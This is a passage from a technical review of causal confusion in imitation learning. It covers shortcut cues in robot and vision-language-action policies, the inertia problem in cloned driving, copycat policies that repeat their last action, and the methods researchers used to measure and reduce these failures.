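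The experiment is also an unusual example of causal confusion. The six cubes never moved or changed colour, so on their own they carried no information about what the arms should do. Plain ACT may have used them as landmarks, or it may have failed because the image looked unfamiliar, which would be covariate shift. Varying the training scenes worked even better than the mask when the scenes resembled the test. Training with one to six cubes, each number equally often, in varying places and colours gave 91%, but always using six gave 34%.

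Adding objects can be just as harmful. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained ACT on uncluttered scenes, where it succeeded in over 98% of trials on two simulated tasks. When they added lookalike objects and containers, success fell to 39.5% and 14%. With three objects of the target's colour on the table, the arm picked the right one in only 39% of trials. It could still perform the movements, since it lifted the object 94% of the time after a correct pick. In the training scenes, nothing else had the target's colour, so colour was enough to find it.

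Chavan and colleagues then pasted artificial distractors into the training images, which raised success to 100% and 64%. They also trained a version that was given a picture of the target and learned to attend to whichever object mattered at the time. Its success rates were 94.5% and 88.5%. On a real robot arm with distractors, plain ACT failed all 40 trials, while this version succeeded in 25.

### Telling the robot what matters

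A person who demonstrates a task usually knows which objects matter. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the person to tell the robot. In their example, a cup always stands next to a bowl during the demonstrations. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup, "go to the cup" and "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" send the robot to the same place, as does any weighted average of the two. If someone then moves the bowl by 30 cm, a robot that gives both rules equal weight misses the cup by 15 cm. Dai and colleagues prove the general version for linear policies, showing that if a set of weights V gives zero for every recorded input, adding V to the correct weights changes none of the predictions on the recordings.

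In their method, the person sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. Software locates the objects in the images and blacks out everything else. The robot learns a policy from the masked images, and some of the policy's internal features are trained to match the markers' positions. A second network then learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

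In a simulated test, the demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right side of a table. After 120 demonstrations, the robot picked up the block from the middle almost every time, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labeled with the positions of the relevant objects but without demonstrated actions.

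Dai and colleagues also asked ten people to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, people gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations or about 9 with markers and speech. The robot did significantly better with the markers and speech, despite having fewer demonstrations. Eight of the ten people had interacted with robots before, so beginners might find the markers harder to use.

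### Shortcuts in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it on demonstrations. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on a real robot that puts a named object into a named container. They tested two shortcuts with 50 trials each. In one test, they placed a distractor near the camera on the robot's wrist, because in the recorded demonstrations the object filling that camera's view was nearly always the target. In the other, they made the gripper close on nothing. In successful demonstrations, the robot always lifts after the gripper closes, so a policy can learn to lift without checking whether it is holding anything.

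| Training | Picks the distractor | Lifts after an empty grasp | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 68% | 82% | 42% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 66% | 80% | 48% |
| Without the wrist camera | 12% | 88% | 26% |
| Altered training data | 20% | 24% | 84% |

Removing the wrist camera is like masking the dashboard. It mostly eliminates the distraction, but the robot also needs that camera to guide its hand, and without it the arm selected the right object in only 48% of trials. The brake light is an easier case because the driver doesn't need it.

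Liu and colleagues instead made three changes to the training data. They inserted distractors into the wrist images away from the gripper's path, so that the recorded action was still correct. They also wrote more detailed instructions and added pieces of random and failed movements, labelled with what the robot was actually doing. In the successful demonstrations, a lift always follows a closed gripper, so they contain no example of the right response to an empty grasp. The added movements alone reduced lifts after an empty grasp from 82% to 44%, although they included no demonstrations of recovery.

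They also propose a way to detect shortcuts without running the robot. It applies the logic of do(x), changing one part of the input and checking how the predicted action responds. R is the size of the response to edits that shouldn't matter, such as a distractor off to the side. S is the share of the correct change that the policy makes when an edit should matter, for example when the instruction names a different object. The score is

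2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores the input altogether has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided these failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related error in a packing task. The models skipped a burger and went straight to the fries because they had learned to associate the sight of one remaining burger with the next step.

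The camera's viewpoint can even override the instruction. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained models on two simulated tasks, each recorded from its own viewpoint, and then tested them with the viewpoints swapped. In 99% of trials, π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, and it never completed the instructed one. SmolVLA, a smaller model trained on the same recordings, never attempted the wrong task, although it completed the right one only 10% of the time. So which rule a model learns, among those that fit the data, depends on the network as well as the recordings.

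To weaken the shortcut, Gerigk and colleagues added a small network that predicts the task from the image features, and trained the features to make that prediction harder. With the viewpoints swapped, π0 then completed the instructed task in 48% of trials and never attempted the wrong one. The method was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time and average success with the original viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%.

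*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with ten tasks. The basic model did the wrong task in 73% of trials and never completed the right one. Adding images with artificially varied viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting only reduced wrong tasks to 69% and raised success to 2%. Kim and colleagues then also trained the model to predict features of upcoming images that don't change with the viewpoint or background, which reduced wrong tasks to 5% and raised success to 58%. On a real robot, success at following instructions with swapped viewpoints rose from 29.7% to 80.2%. They caution that a background pattern can be irrelevant in one task and important in another, so training a model to ignore such features may remove information it needs.

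Relying more on the instruction doesn't always help either. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines models in which the instruction overrides the image, so the robot arm can miss the named object after someone moves it.

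## The stopped car that does not start again

A clone can do without a view of the dashboard, but it is harder to do without the car's speed, which a driver needs to know to decide whether to speed up or slow down. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, therefore gave their clone the current speed along with a camera image and a navigation command. The speed then became a false cue for whether to accelerate. After stopping, for example at a red light, the clone had trouble setting off again, and sometimes it never did. The researchers call this the inertia problem. Of the measured cases, it is the most similar to the gas-pedal example, except that the loop keeps the car stopped instead of speeding it up.

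### A cue that keeps the car still

In recordings of city driving, a car that is standing still will almost always still be standing a moment later. Suppose an hour of recordings, at ten readings a second, contains 60 stops of 15 seconds each. The car is stationary at 9,000 of the 36,000 readings. At 60 of those the driver presses the pedal to set off, and the next reading already shows some speed. So

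p(no throttle | speed zero) = 8,940 / 9,000 = 0.993

A clone that drives perfectly except that it never presses the gas pedal when stopped is wrong at 60 of 36,000 readings, or 0.17%. On the road, it does not start again after its first stop.

Speed does influence the expert, who presses the gas pedal harder at low speed when the road is clear. In the recordings, however, low speed goes with no throttle because a red light causes both. The clone therefore learns to associate low speed with no throttle, when it needs to learn to press harder at low speed on a clear road.

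Once the car has stopped, the clone receives a speed reading of zero and gives no throttle, which keeps the speed at zero. An expert who is stationary with a clear road ahead sets off almost at once, so the recordings hardly ever show that situation. If the clone doesn't start when it should, the next image and speed reading are nearly the same as the last, and so is its output.

### The simulator and the NoCrash test

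Codevilla and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that generates camera images of streets with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather. The version they used has two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road. Their expert was a program that knew the exact position of everything in the simulation. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed or stopped for pedestrians and other cars. They recorded more than 400 hours of its driving in the larger town, in four kinds of weather, and kept 100 hours after filtering.

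During part of the recording, the researchers pushed the steering off course for up to two seconds at a time and kept the expert's corrections as training data. This provided examples of recovery, which Pomerleau had recommended in 1989. But the pushes affected only the steering, so the clone could learn from them how to return to its lane, not how to set off again after a needless stop.

Codevilla and colleagues' test, NoCrash, consists of 25 drives, each to a set destination, repeated on empty roads, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A drive succeeds if the car arrives within a time limit without a collision above a fixed strength. Running a red light doesn't end the drive. The clone drives in the training town and in the smaller town it has never seen. In each town, it drives in familiar weather and in two new kinds of weather.

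They counted a drive as an inertia failure if it ran out of time and the clone had spent at least the last 8 seconds standing still without trying to use the throttle. This criterion shows that the car was stuck, but not which input kept it there. A clone might stand still because its speed reading is zero, or because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Giving a stationary clone a false speed reading would separate the two explanations, since only a clone that relies on its speed would then set off.

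### More recordings, more stalls

Codevilla and colleagues trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best overall results in most conditions. The results on empty roads, where there is no other traffic to hit or wait for, show the difference most clearly:

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Out of time, 10 hours | Out of time, 100 hours |
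|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Training town, new weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

In the new town with new weather, the clone trained on 100 hours of data failed far more often than the one trained on 10 hours, and nearly all the extra failures were drives that ran out of time. Collisions fell from 5% to 3%. The 100-hour clone also ran 78% of the red lights it met there, compared with 64% for the 10-hour clone, so excessive caution at traffic lights doesn't explain why it stood still. In the training town, the extra data had reduced the share of red lights run from 47% to 27%.

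More data did no such harm in the table's other three conditions, and it helped a little in the new town with familiar weather. Some of the differences may be due to chance. Two clones that differed only in their random training seed could behave quite differently, so that one often hit other cars while the other often stopped for no reason. As with the two rules for the gas pedal, the recordings don't determine how much a clone relies on each cue.

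The rise in inertia failures is better supported than any single row because it also appeared in averages over four training runs. The networks in those runs started from random weights, whereas the main clones started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the runs from random weights, overall success improved slightly with more data even though inertia failures became more common. So extra recordings can improve a clone's other skills while making this fault worse.

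### Why more of the same data can strengthen a false cue

As with the wipers, more recordings of the same kind don't change the false correlation. In the example above, the odds of a restart at a stationary reading are 1 to 149 with either 10 or 100 hours of recordings.

Codevilla and colleagues' explanation is that the variety of the recordings grows more slowly than the number of common cases. The extra 90 hours came from the same 2.9 km of road in the same four kinds of weather. A network trained on enough examples of the same few junctions can learn to time its restarts by details found only there, such as a certain building behind the light. Those details are missing in another town, but the network still receives the same speed reading of zero whenever the car is stopped.

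An example with invented numbers shows how this could keep a car stationary. Suppose that in the training town, a light that has just turned green is 1,500 times as common at restarts as during waiting. Multiplying the 1 to 149 odds of setting off by 1,500 gives odds of about 10 to 1 in favour. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the network recognises the scene less clearly, and the factor may be only 30. The odds of setting off are then 30 to 149, a probability of 17%.

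The way the training error is measured can turn this uncertainty into a complete stop. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to minimise the absolute error instead of the squared error. The median minimises the average absolute error, so if the expert presses the pedal in 17% of such cases, the best prediction is exactly zero. Minimising the squared error would give the mean, which is 17% of the usual press.

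This account fits the good results in the training town and the poor ones in the new town with new weather, but the experiments didn't test it directly. It also doesn't explain why results in the new town with familiar weather were unaffected.

A network that is too small can fail in a similar way. When Codevilla and colleagues trained an older network with eight convolutional layers on the new recordings, it fitted only the stretches where the expert was stopped at traffic lights, which are the easiest to predict.

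### Predicting the speed from the image

Their remedy keeps the speed as an input and gives the network a second task. The part that processes the camera image feeds two branches. One combines the image features with the measured speed and predicts the steering, throttle and brake. The other predicts the car's speed from the image features alone. Training reduces the errors of both branches together.

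A single image doesn't show movement, so the second branch can estimate the speed only from things that would make an expert drive fast or slowly, such as free space, a bend or the colour of a traffic light. The image features must therefore contain this information, and the first branch can use it too. In terms of the calculation above, the extra task strengthens the evidence from the scene, which can then outweigh the evidence from the speed.

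These are the success rates with and without the speed-prediction branch, for clones trained on 10 hours of driving:

| Traffic | Training conditions, without | Training conditions, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

In the new town and weather, the gain is large on empty roads, but in regular traffic it is no bigger than the variation between runs. Success also depends on more than restarting, particularly in dense traffic, where most failures were collisions. So the table doesn't show how many inertia failures the branch prevented.

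Codevilla and colleagues say the branch does not fully solve the problem, because some of their clones still got stuck. The network still uses the measured speed to choose the controls, and in the recordings that speed predicts the expert's action. Training the branch makes a better cue available, but using the false one still lowers the training error.

### Cloned driving in 2025 and 2026

Cloned driving has improved a great deal since 2019. Much of the recent work uses Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain one difficult event. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a clone, TransFuser v6, that scored 95, compared with 97 for the expert it imitated. The clone completed 87% of routes without an infraction, and the expert completed 97%.

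The gap is much wider on long routes, averaging 12 km, in a town kept out of the training data. There, TransFuser v6 had a normalised driving score of 4, compared with 58.5 for PDM-Lite, a driving program with hand-written rules. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between the clone and the expert to behaviour cloning itself, and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning.

The recent measurement that comes nearest to the inertia problem is in Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*. They ran eight driving systems on all 220 routes and recorded how much of the time each one was stationary, meaning a speed of at most 0.1 m/s. Six of the eight were:

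| System | Time stationary | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46 |
| UniAD | 46% | 38 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 88 |
| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | 20% | 97 |
| TransFuser v6 | 20% | 94 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 87 |

VAD and UniAD, the two camera-based planners from the nuScenes comparison, stood still for more than twice as long as PDM-Lite, which completes over 90% of the routes without an infraction. These figures don't measure inertia failures alone, because they include proper stops at lights and behind other cars, as well as time spent stuck after a collision. Still, prolonged standing isn't inevitable in a learned driver, since TransFuser v6 was stationary for about as long as PDM-Lite.

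Standing still can even improve a system's results. Bench2Drive also rates passenger comfort second by second, and a stationary car passes every check. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort rating and the time spent stationary, so the systems that got stuck most often were rated the most comfortable. When they rated comfort per metre driven instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

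The main driving score has a related weakness. On a ten-route subset, a program that ignored its sensors and drove toward the next point on the route at a constant 5 m/s scored 49, only a few points below UniAD and VAD under the standard rules. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that scores of this kind don't separate an agent's decision to stop from its other decisions, and that learned drivers differ from the expert most in stopping. The comparison with the expert covers only three families of test situations in which stopping is an option.

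A clone that receives its own speed doesn't always get stuck. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* describes a small network that takes both speed and acceleration as inputs. After training on about 3.3 hours of recordings, it drove for hours without a collision while the author watched. But it was alone on the road, and the brake was in use in only 2% of its training data. Long stops must have been rare, which would make zero speed a much weaker cue to stay stopped than in city traffic.

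### Leaving the speed out

Some developers avoid the problem by leaving the car's speed out of the planner's inputs. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, describe a cloned planner that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator. In early experiments, adding the car's speed hurt more than it helped, which they attribute to causal confusion.

A planner that isn't given the car's speed has to estimate it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They infer that the planner treats a high limit as evidence that the car is going fast and needs a long distance to brake. A slow-moving car might then stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the learned braking pattern.

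The planner had also learned to rely on the car's rotation, another cue that its own actions produce. In the recordings, the expert steers out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so a car that has begun to turn is a reliable sign of a clear road. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested this by rotating the car in the simulator while oncoming traffic blocked the way. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. If the planner starts to steer out by mistake, the turn itself can therefore cause it to continue. Since the test changed the rotation but not the traffic, it is stronger evidence of a false cue than a count of stuck cars.

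Tang and colleagues compromise by adding a separate branch that does use the car's motion, then combining its plan with the one based on the scene.

### Better examples to copy

The real cause of an expert's action may be invisible to the clone, like the rain in the wiper example. An expert in a simulator may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, for instance. Nguyen and colleagues changed their expert so that it ignored road users outside the clone's view and drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain. This raised the clone's score from 22.5 to 34 on routes of about 2 km, with the same network and the same amount of data, although the new expert drove no better than the old one.

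Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame causal confusion on the recorded paths. A driver's path wanders a little for reasons the scene doesn't explain, and a clone that tries to reproduce the wandering may link it to irrelevant details. They replaced most of the target path with the lane's centre line, as detected by the system's own perception. The planner also learned to choose among the available lanes, and training penalised paths that overlapped with the predicted positions of other road users.

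On Bench2Drive, their system had a driving score of 78 and completed 49% of routes without an infraction. VAD, which they based their design on, had a score of 42 and completed 15%. In merging and overtaking, the full version succeeded in 54% of cases and a version trained purely by imitation in 15%. A version that didn't imitate the expert's path succeeded in 33%, although its average distance from that path was 2.89 m, more than three times that of the version trained purely by imitation.

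The new system also had a much lower comfort rating than VAD (12 compared with 46). Given what Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found about that rating, the new system probably stood still much less. But Huang and colleagues didn't test which inputs their planner relied on. Lane centres and collision penalties would help a planner even if causal confusion weren't the problem, so the results are weak evidence for their diagnosis.

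*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's gaze to teach the clone which parts of an image matter. An eye tracker records where a person looks while driving or playing a game. For each image, software makes a map with bright areas around the places the person looked at just before, during and just after that moment. Training adds a penalty when the network's strongest responses to the image lie outside the bright areas. The finished clone doesn't need an eye tracker.

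The dataset covers 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. The method raised the average game score by 13.0% over plain behaviour cloning, and by 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action, as in the tests by de Haan and colleagues. This larger gain would be expected if the method works by drawing the network away from false cues. The abstract's figures of 179% for Atari and 76% for CARLA compare the method's gain with that of the next best method, and are not increases in score.

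In CARLA, the driving score rose by 8.2% on routes from the recordings and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. These gains are less certain than the Atari ones because Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one clone per method in CARLA and tested it on 40 routes of each kind.

Gaze can show that a driver waiting at a junction is watching the traffic light, which may help a clone notice when the light changes. It doesn't indicate how much weight the clone should give a separate speed reading. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for confusion that arises over time, when an expert's successive actions are so alike that a clone can succeed in training by repeating the last one.

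## Policies that repeat their last action

A clone given information about the recent past may predict the expert's actions better and still drive worse. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) found this in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They recorded 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's navigation program and trained clones to choose among nine actions, each combining a direction (left, straight or right) with a speed (fast, slow or stop). Every clone received a front view from the car and an overhead picture of nearby cars and pedestrians. In one version, the overhead picture also showed the car's recent path.

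| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance between interventions | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.4 | 6.5 |

An intervention means the car got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds and the game's program took over. Wang and colleagues call the prediction error perplexity, but they also describe it as cross-entropy, which fits better because perplexity can't be less than 1. If it is cross-entropy, the clone with history gave the expert's actions a typical probability of 43% (e^−0.834), compared with 37% for the other clone.

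The driving figures don't quite agree, since 1.3 interventions per 100 m would mean one every 77 m, not every 269 m. Collisions also varied a lot from run to run. Both problems make the absolute numbers doubtful, but the comparison came out the same way when the overhead picture always had north at the top. In that setup, adding history reduced the distance between interventions from 236 m to 97 m and raised collisions from 2.5 to 6.6.

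Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to the expert's data. But the error on held-out recordings went down, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense. De Haan and colleagues cite this study, among other driving studies, as evidence of causal confusion.

### What a second image reveals

A driver needs some memory because a single image doesn't show speed. Suppose the camera shows a car 20 m ahead. If that car was also 20 m ahead a tenth of a second ago, both cars are going the same speed. If it was 22 m ahead, the gap is closing at 20 m/s and will be gone in one second. The latest image is the same in both cases, but the driver has to brake hard only in the second.

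Unfortunately, the earlier image also shows how the driver's own car is moving, and so what the driver was just doing with the pedals and the wheel. For this reason, LeCun, Muller and colleagues chose not to use several successive images in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*. Their robot, a 50 cm truck, used two cameras to steer around obstacles. They trained its network on 95,000 pairs of images recorded while a person drove the truck by remote control in the winter of 2003–04.

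LeCun and colleagues expected successive images to make nearby obstacles easier to detect. But people steer smoothly, so the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle, and it is easy to compute from successive images. They argued that their network would therefore learn to continue the current turn, and that the robot would end up driving in circles. In terms of the gas-pedal example, its loop gain would be about 1, so a turn would neither grow nor die away. They didn't report testing this, and the truck they built had no memory.

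### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. Suppose a recording has 200 readings, and the expert brakes for the first 150 and uses the throttle for the last 50, after the light changes. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at reading 151, so it is right 99.5% of the time on this recording. When the policy drives the car, it keeps braking after the light turns green.

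Wen and colleagues expect the problem when two conditions hold:

- The expert's successive actions are strongly correlated.
- The clone can easily recover the expert's past actions from what it observes.

Two images or a trail of past positions can be enough to meet the second condition.

In a follow-up, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, estimate when copying wins. Let *c* be the share of recorded moments at which the expert's past actions don't predict the current one, and suppose that copying costs an error of 1 at each of them. Let *m* be the error, on the same recordings, of the policy that would actually drive best. Training prefers the copycat policy if

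m > c

In the traffic-light recording, *c* is 0.5%, so a clone that watches the light and misjudges 1% of the readings has a higher error rate than one that ignores it. Blurry images or an inconsistent expert make this more likely by raising *m*. Recording more often has a similar effect, because doubling the readings per second halves *c* when the light still changes only once.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't rigorous. The inequality compares only two policies, and a third might have lower error than copying and still drive well. For example, a policy could repeat its last action except when the light is clearly green.

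### Testing for copying

The 2020 paper also proposes a test, which asks whether the clone's actions are easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's are. Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots whose experts had learned by reinforcement learning. They hid the robots' velocities, so that a single observation contained only the positions of the joints, and trained clones on two successive observations. They then recorded the clones in action and trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. A second network did the same for the expert. These were the networks' squared errors on held-out runs for three of the robots:

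| Robot | Expert | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.0086 | 0.0011 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 0.0247 | 0.0046 |
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 |

The clone was more predictable than the expert on all six robots. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn.

This doesn't prove that copying caused the failures. A robot that has fallen or is standing still is also easy to predict, and some clones of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving. Wen and colleagues do show the order of events in one case, where a Walker2D clone kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and then fell.

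Memory still helped on five of the six robots, where clones with two observations earned more reward than clones with one, although the difference was small for Hopper. On Humanoid, the reward fell slightly even though the held-out error also fell. A single observation gave these clones no information about speed, so they had more to gain from a second one than a driver who can read a speedometer. Repeating the last action can therefore hold a clone back even where memory helps it overall.

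### An adversary that looks for the last action

The remedy of Wen and colleagues lets the clone keep its memory but removes the information that makes copying possible. It trains three networks together:

1. An encoder E turns the observations into a list of features, *e*.
2. A decoder F predicts the expert's current action, aₜ, from the features.
3. An adversary D tries to work out the expert's previous action, aₜ₋₁, from the features and the current action.

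The encoder and decoder are trained to make the following quantity small, while the adversary is trained to make it large:

error(F(e), aₜ) − α · error(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

The first term is the ordinary cloning error. The second, weighted by α, rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts poorly. An information bottleneck also adds noise to the features and penalizes the encoder for each bit of information it passes on.

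The adversary receives the current action because the current and previous actions are usually the same, so an encoder that removed all information about the previous action would also remove what the decoder needs. Suppose the features from the traffic-light recording contain only the colour of the light. An adversary given only these features can predict "brake" at red and "throttle" at green, and it will be right about the previous action at 199 of the 200 readings. The encoder could prevent this only by removing the colour of the light.

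If the adversary is also given the current action, it can predict that the previous action was the same, which is correct for 199 of the 200 readings without using the features. For the remaining reading, a copy of the previous action helps the adversary, but the colour of the light doesn't. The penalty therefore applies to the copy and not to the colour.

Measurements on Hopper show that the method worked as intended. Wen and colleagues trained a new network to recover the previous action from the features and the current action. Its squared error was 0.0004 with the ordinary clone's features and 0.0060 with the features from adversarial training, which was no better than the 0.0050 it achieved with the current action alone.

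These are the average rewards per run, with the 2019 search for causes by de Haan and colleagues for comparison:

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Search for causes | Adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 145 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 474 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 714 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Reacher (an arm) | −79 | −64 | −68 | −54 | −10 |
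| Ant (four legs) | 1,300 | 1,750 | – | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | – | 671 | 4,963 |

The adversarial method had the highest average reward of the four methods on every robot. It came close to the expert on HalfCheetah and Ant but made little difference on Humanoid. The adversarial method uses only the recordings, whereas the search for causes also had 100 interactions with the simulator. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did considerably better on Walker2D, with a reward of 2,170.

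The search for causes did worse than ordinary cloning from two observations on all four robots where it ran, and it couldn't handle the many inputs of Ant and Humanoid. Wen and colleagues think it failed to separate the observations into independent features. This fits the earlier MountainCar experiment, in which the search did worse after de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs together. The search has a harder job, though, because it has to discover which inputs are nuisance correlates, whereas the adversarial method is given the nuisance correlate, which is the previous action.

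The adversary accounted for only part of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, the information bottleneck alone reached a reward of 1,260, as high as the full method. Giving the adversary the current action made a large difference on Hopper, where the reward was only 322 without it, but made no difference on Walker2D.

Wen and colleagues also report that their gains on camera images were not yet significant. Their 2021 method is simpler and was designed to work with images. A small network learns to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone, and the clone's training then gives more weight to the moments when this network fails. If reading 151 in the traffic-light recording gets a weight of 100 and every other reading a weight of 1, the weighted error of copying the last action rises from 0.5% to 33% (100/299). Wen and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods on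 three simulated robots and in dense CARLA traffic, all with image inputs. A possible weakness is that the method would also give a high weight to moments when the expert's hand merely slipped.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a later method that did better than this one on CARLA's NoCrash test. The paper also includes an intervention experiment that measures how much a clone copies. Ordinary cloning with history copied the most, the weighted version copied less, and the new method copied the least, at 16%. An intervention is better evidence than the predictability test because it distinguishes a clone that copies from one that is merely stuck.

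### ChauffeurNet: hiding the past and adding mistakes

Waymo, a self-driving car company, had already tried a more direct approach in 2018. *ChauffeurNet* describes a network that receives an overhead drawing of the road, the traffic lights and other road users, along with a trail of dots showing its own car's positions over the last eight seconds. To stop the network from just extending the trail, the researchers deleted all but the current position in a random half of the training examples, so that in those examples it had to use the surroundings to predict what the driver did next.

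Hiding the trail doesn't teach a network to recover from its own mistakes, so the researchers also created synthetic departures from the lane. They took a recorded stretch of driving, shifted the car's position at the middle of it by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth path through the new position, keeping the original start and end. Each example gave the network a car in the wrong place and a path that led back. These examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. Some of the synthetic paths hit other cars or left the road, and the researchers added penalties for predicting such paths.

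They tested five versions of the network in simulation, each adding to or changing the one before:

| Version | Recovers its lane near a bend | Hits a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, past hidden in half the examples | never | about half the time |
| + synthetic departures | half the time | about half the time |
| + penalties for collisions and leaving the road | half the time | about half the time |
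| Same, with less weight on imitation | always | about half the time |
| Same, with imitation switched off in a random half of examples | always | 10% |

Each test had only 20 variations, so small differences mean little. All five versions stopped at stop signs and red lights and stayed in their lanes in simple tests. When the researchers erased the stop signs from the drawings, the final version no longer stopped, which shows that it was responding to the signs. The final version also drove a real car, but its error on ordinary recordings was larger than that of the first version, which couldn't recover its lane at all.

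The ablations give good evidence about the departures and penalties but none about hiding the past, because all five versions hid it. In the robot experiments of Wen and colleagues, randomly hiding the earlier observation gave lower rewards than ordinary two-observation cloning on five of the six robots. The earlier observation was the clone's only source of information about speed in those experiments. ChauffeurNet's network needed little from the trail, since the drawing also showed the recent movements of other road users.

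### Memory in later systems

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on nuPlan, which contains 1,300 hours of real driving and a simulator that lets a planner take over for 15 seconds. They changed what the planner knew about its own car and scored it from 0 to 100, both on recordings and in closed loop:

| Information about its own car | Score on recordings | Closed-loop score |
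|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90 | 61 |
| Current position and heading | 81 | 86 |
| Same, plus speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88 | 83 |
| Same, with the additions hidden at random in training | 87 | 86 |

The planner with a memory predicted best but drove by far the worst. Cheng and colleagues also found that a planner without a memory can rely on the current steering angle as a shortcut. When they changed only this angle from 0.15 to 0.5 radians in a left turn, the planned path left the road. Hiding such inputs at random made the planner less sensitive to them.

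Their results also help to distinguish failures caused by copying from those caused by a lack of recovery examples. Adding synthetic departures from the route, with corrected paths back to it, raised the closed-loop score from 72 to 81 for the planner given only its position and heading. The planner given past motion scored about 65 with or without these examples. Recovery examples seem to do little for a planner that still relies on its own past motion.

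*Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) describes a failure much like that of the gas-pedal car in a model that controls all the cars in simulated traffic. When the model received each car's path over the last second, the cars accelerated or braked too much, and 7.4% of them collided. The researchers then hid this history in half of the training examples and removed it completely when the model was in control. Collisions fell to 2.5%, and the average distance from the recorded paths fell from 4.2 m to 1.4 m. The model still received each car's current speed, which is all the driver's rule needs in the gas-pedal example.

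Hiding the past is less useful when a planner learns from the results of its own driving. *CarPlanner* (2025) reports that doing so improved closed-loop driving after imitation learning but worsened it after reinforcement learning, where hiding the past interfered with estimating how good each action was.

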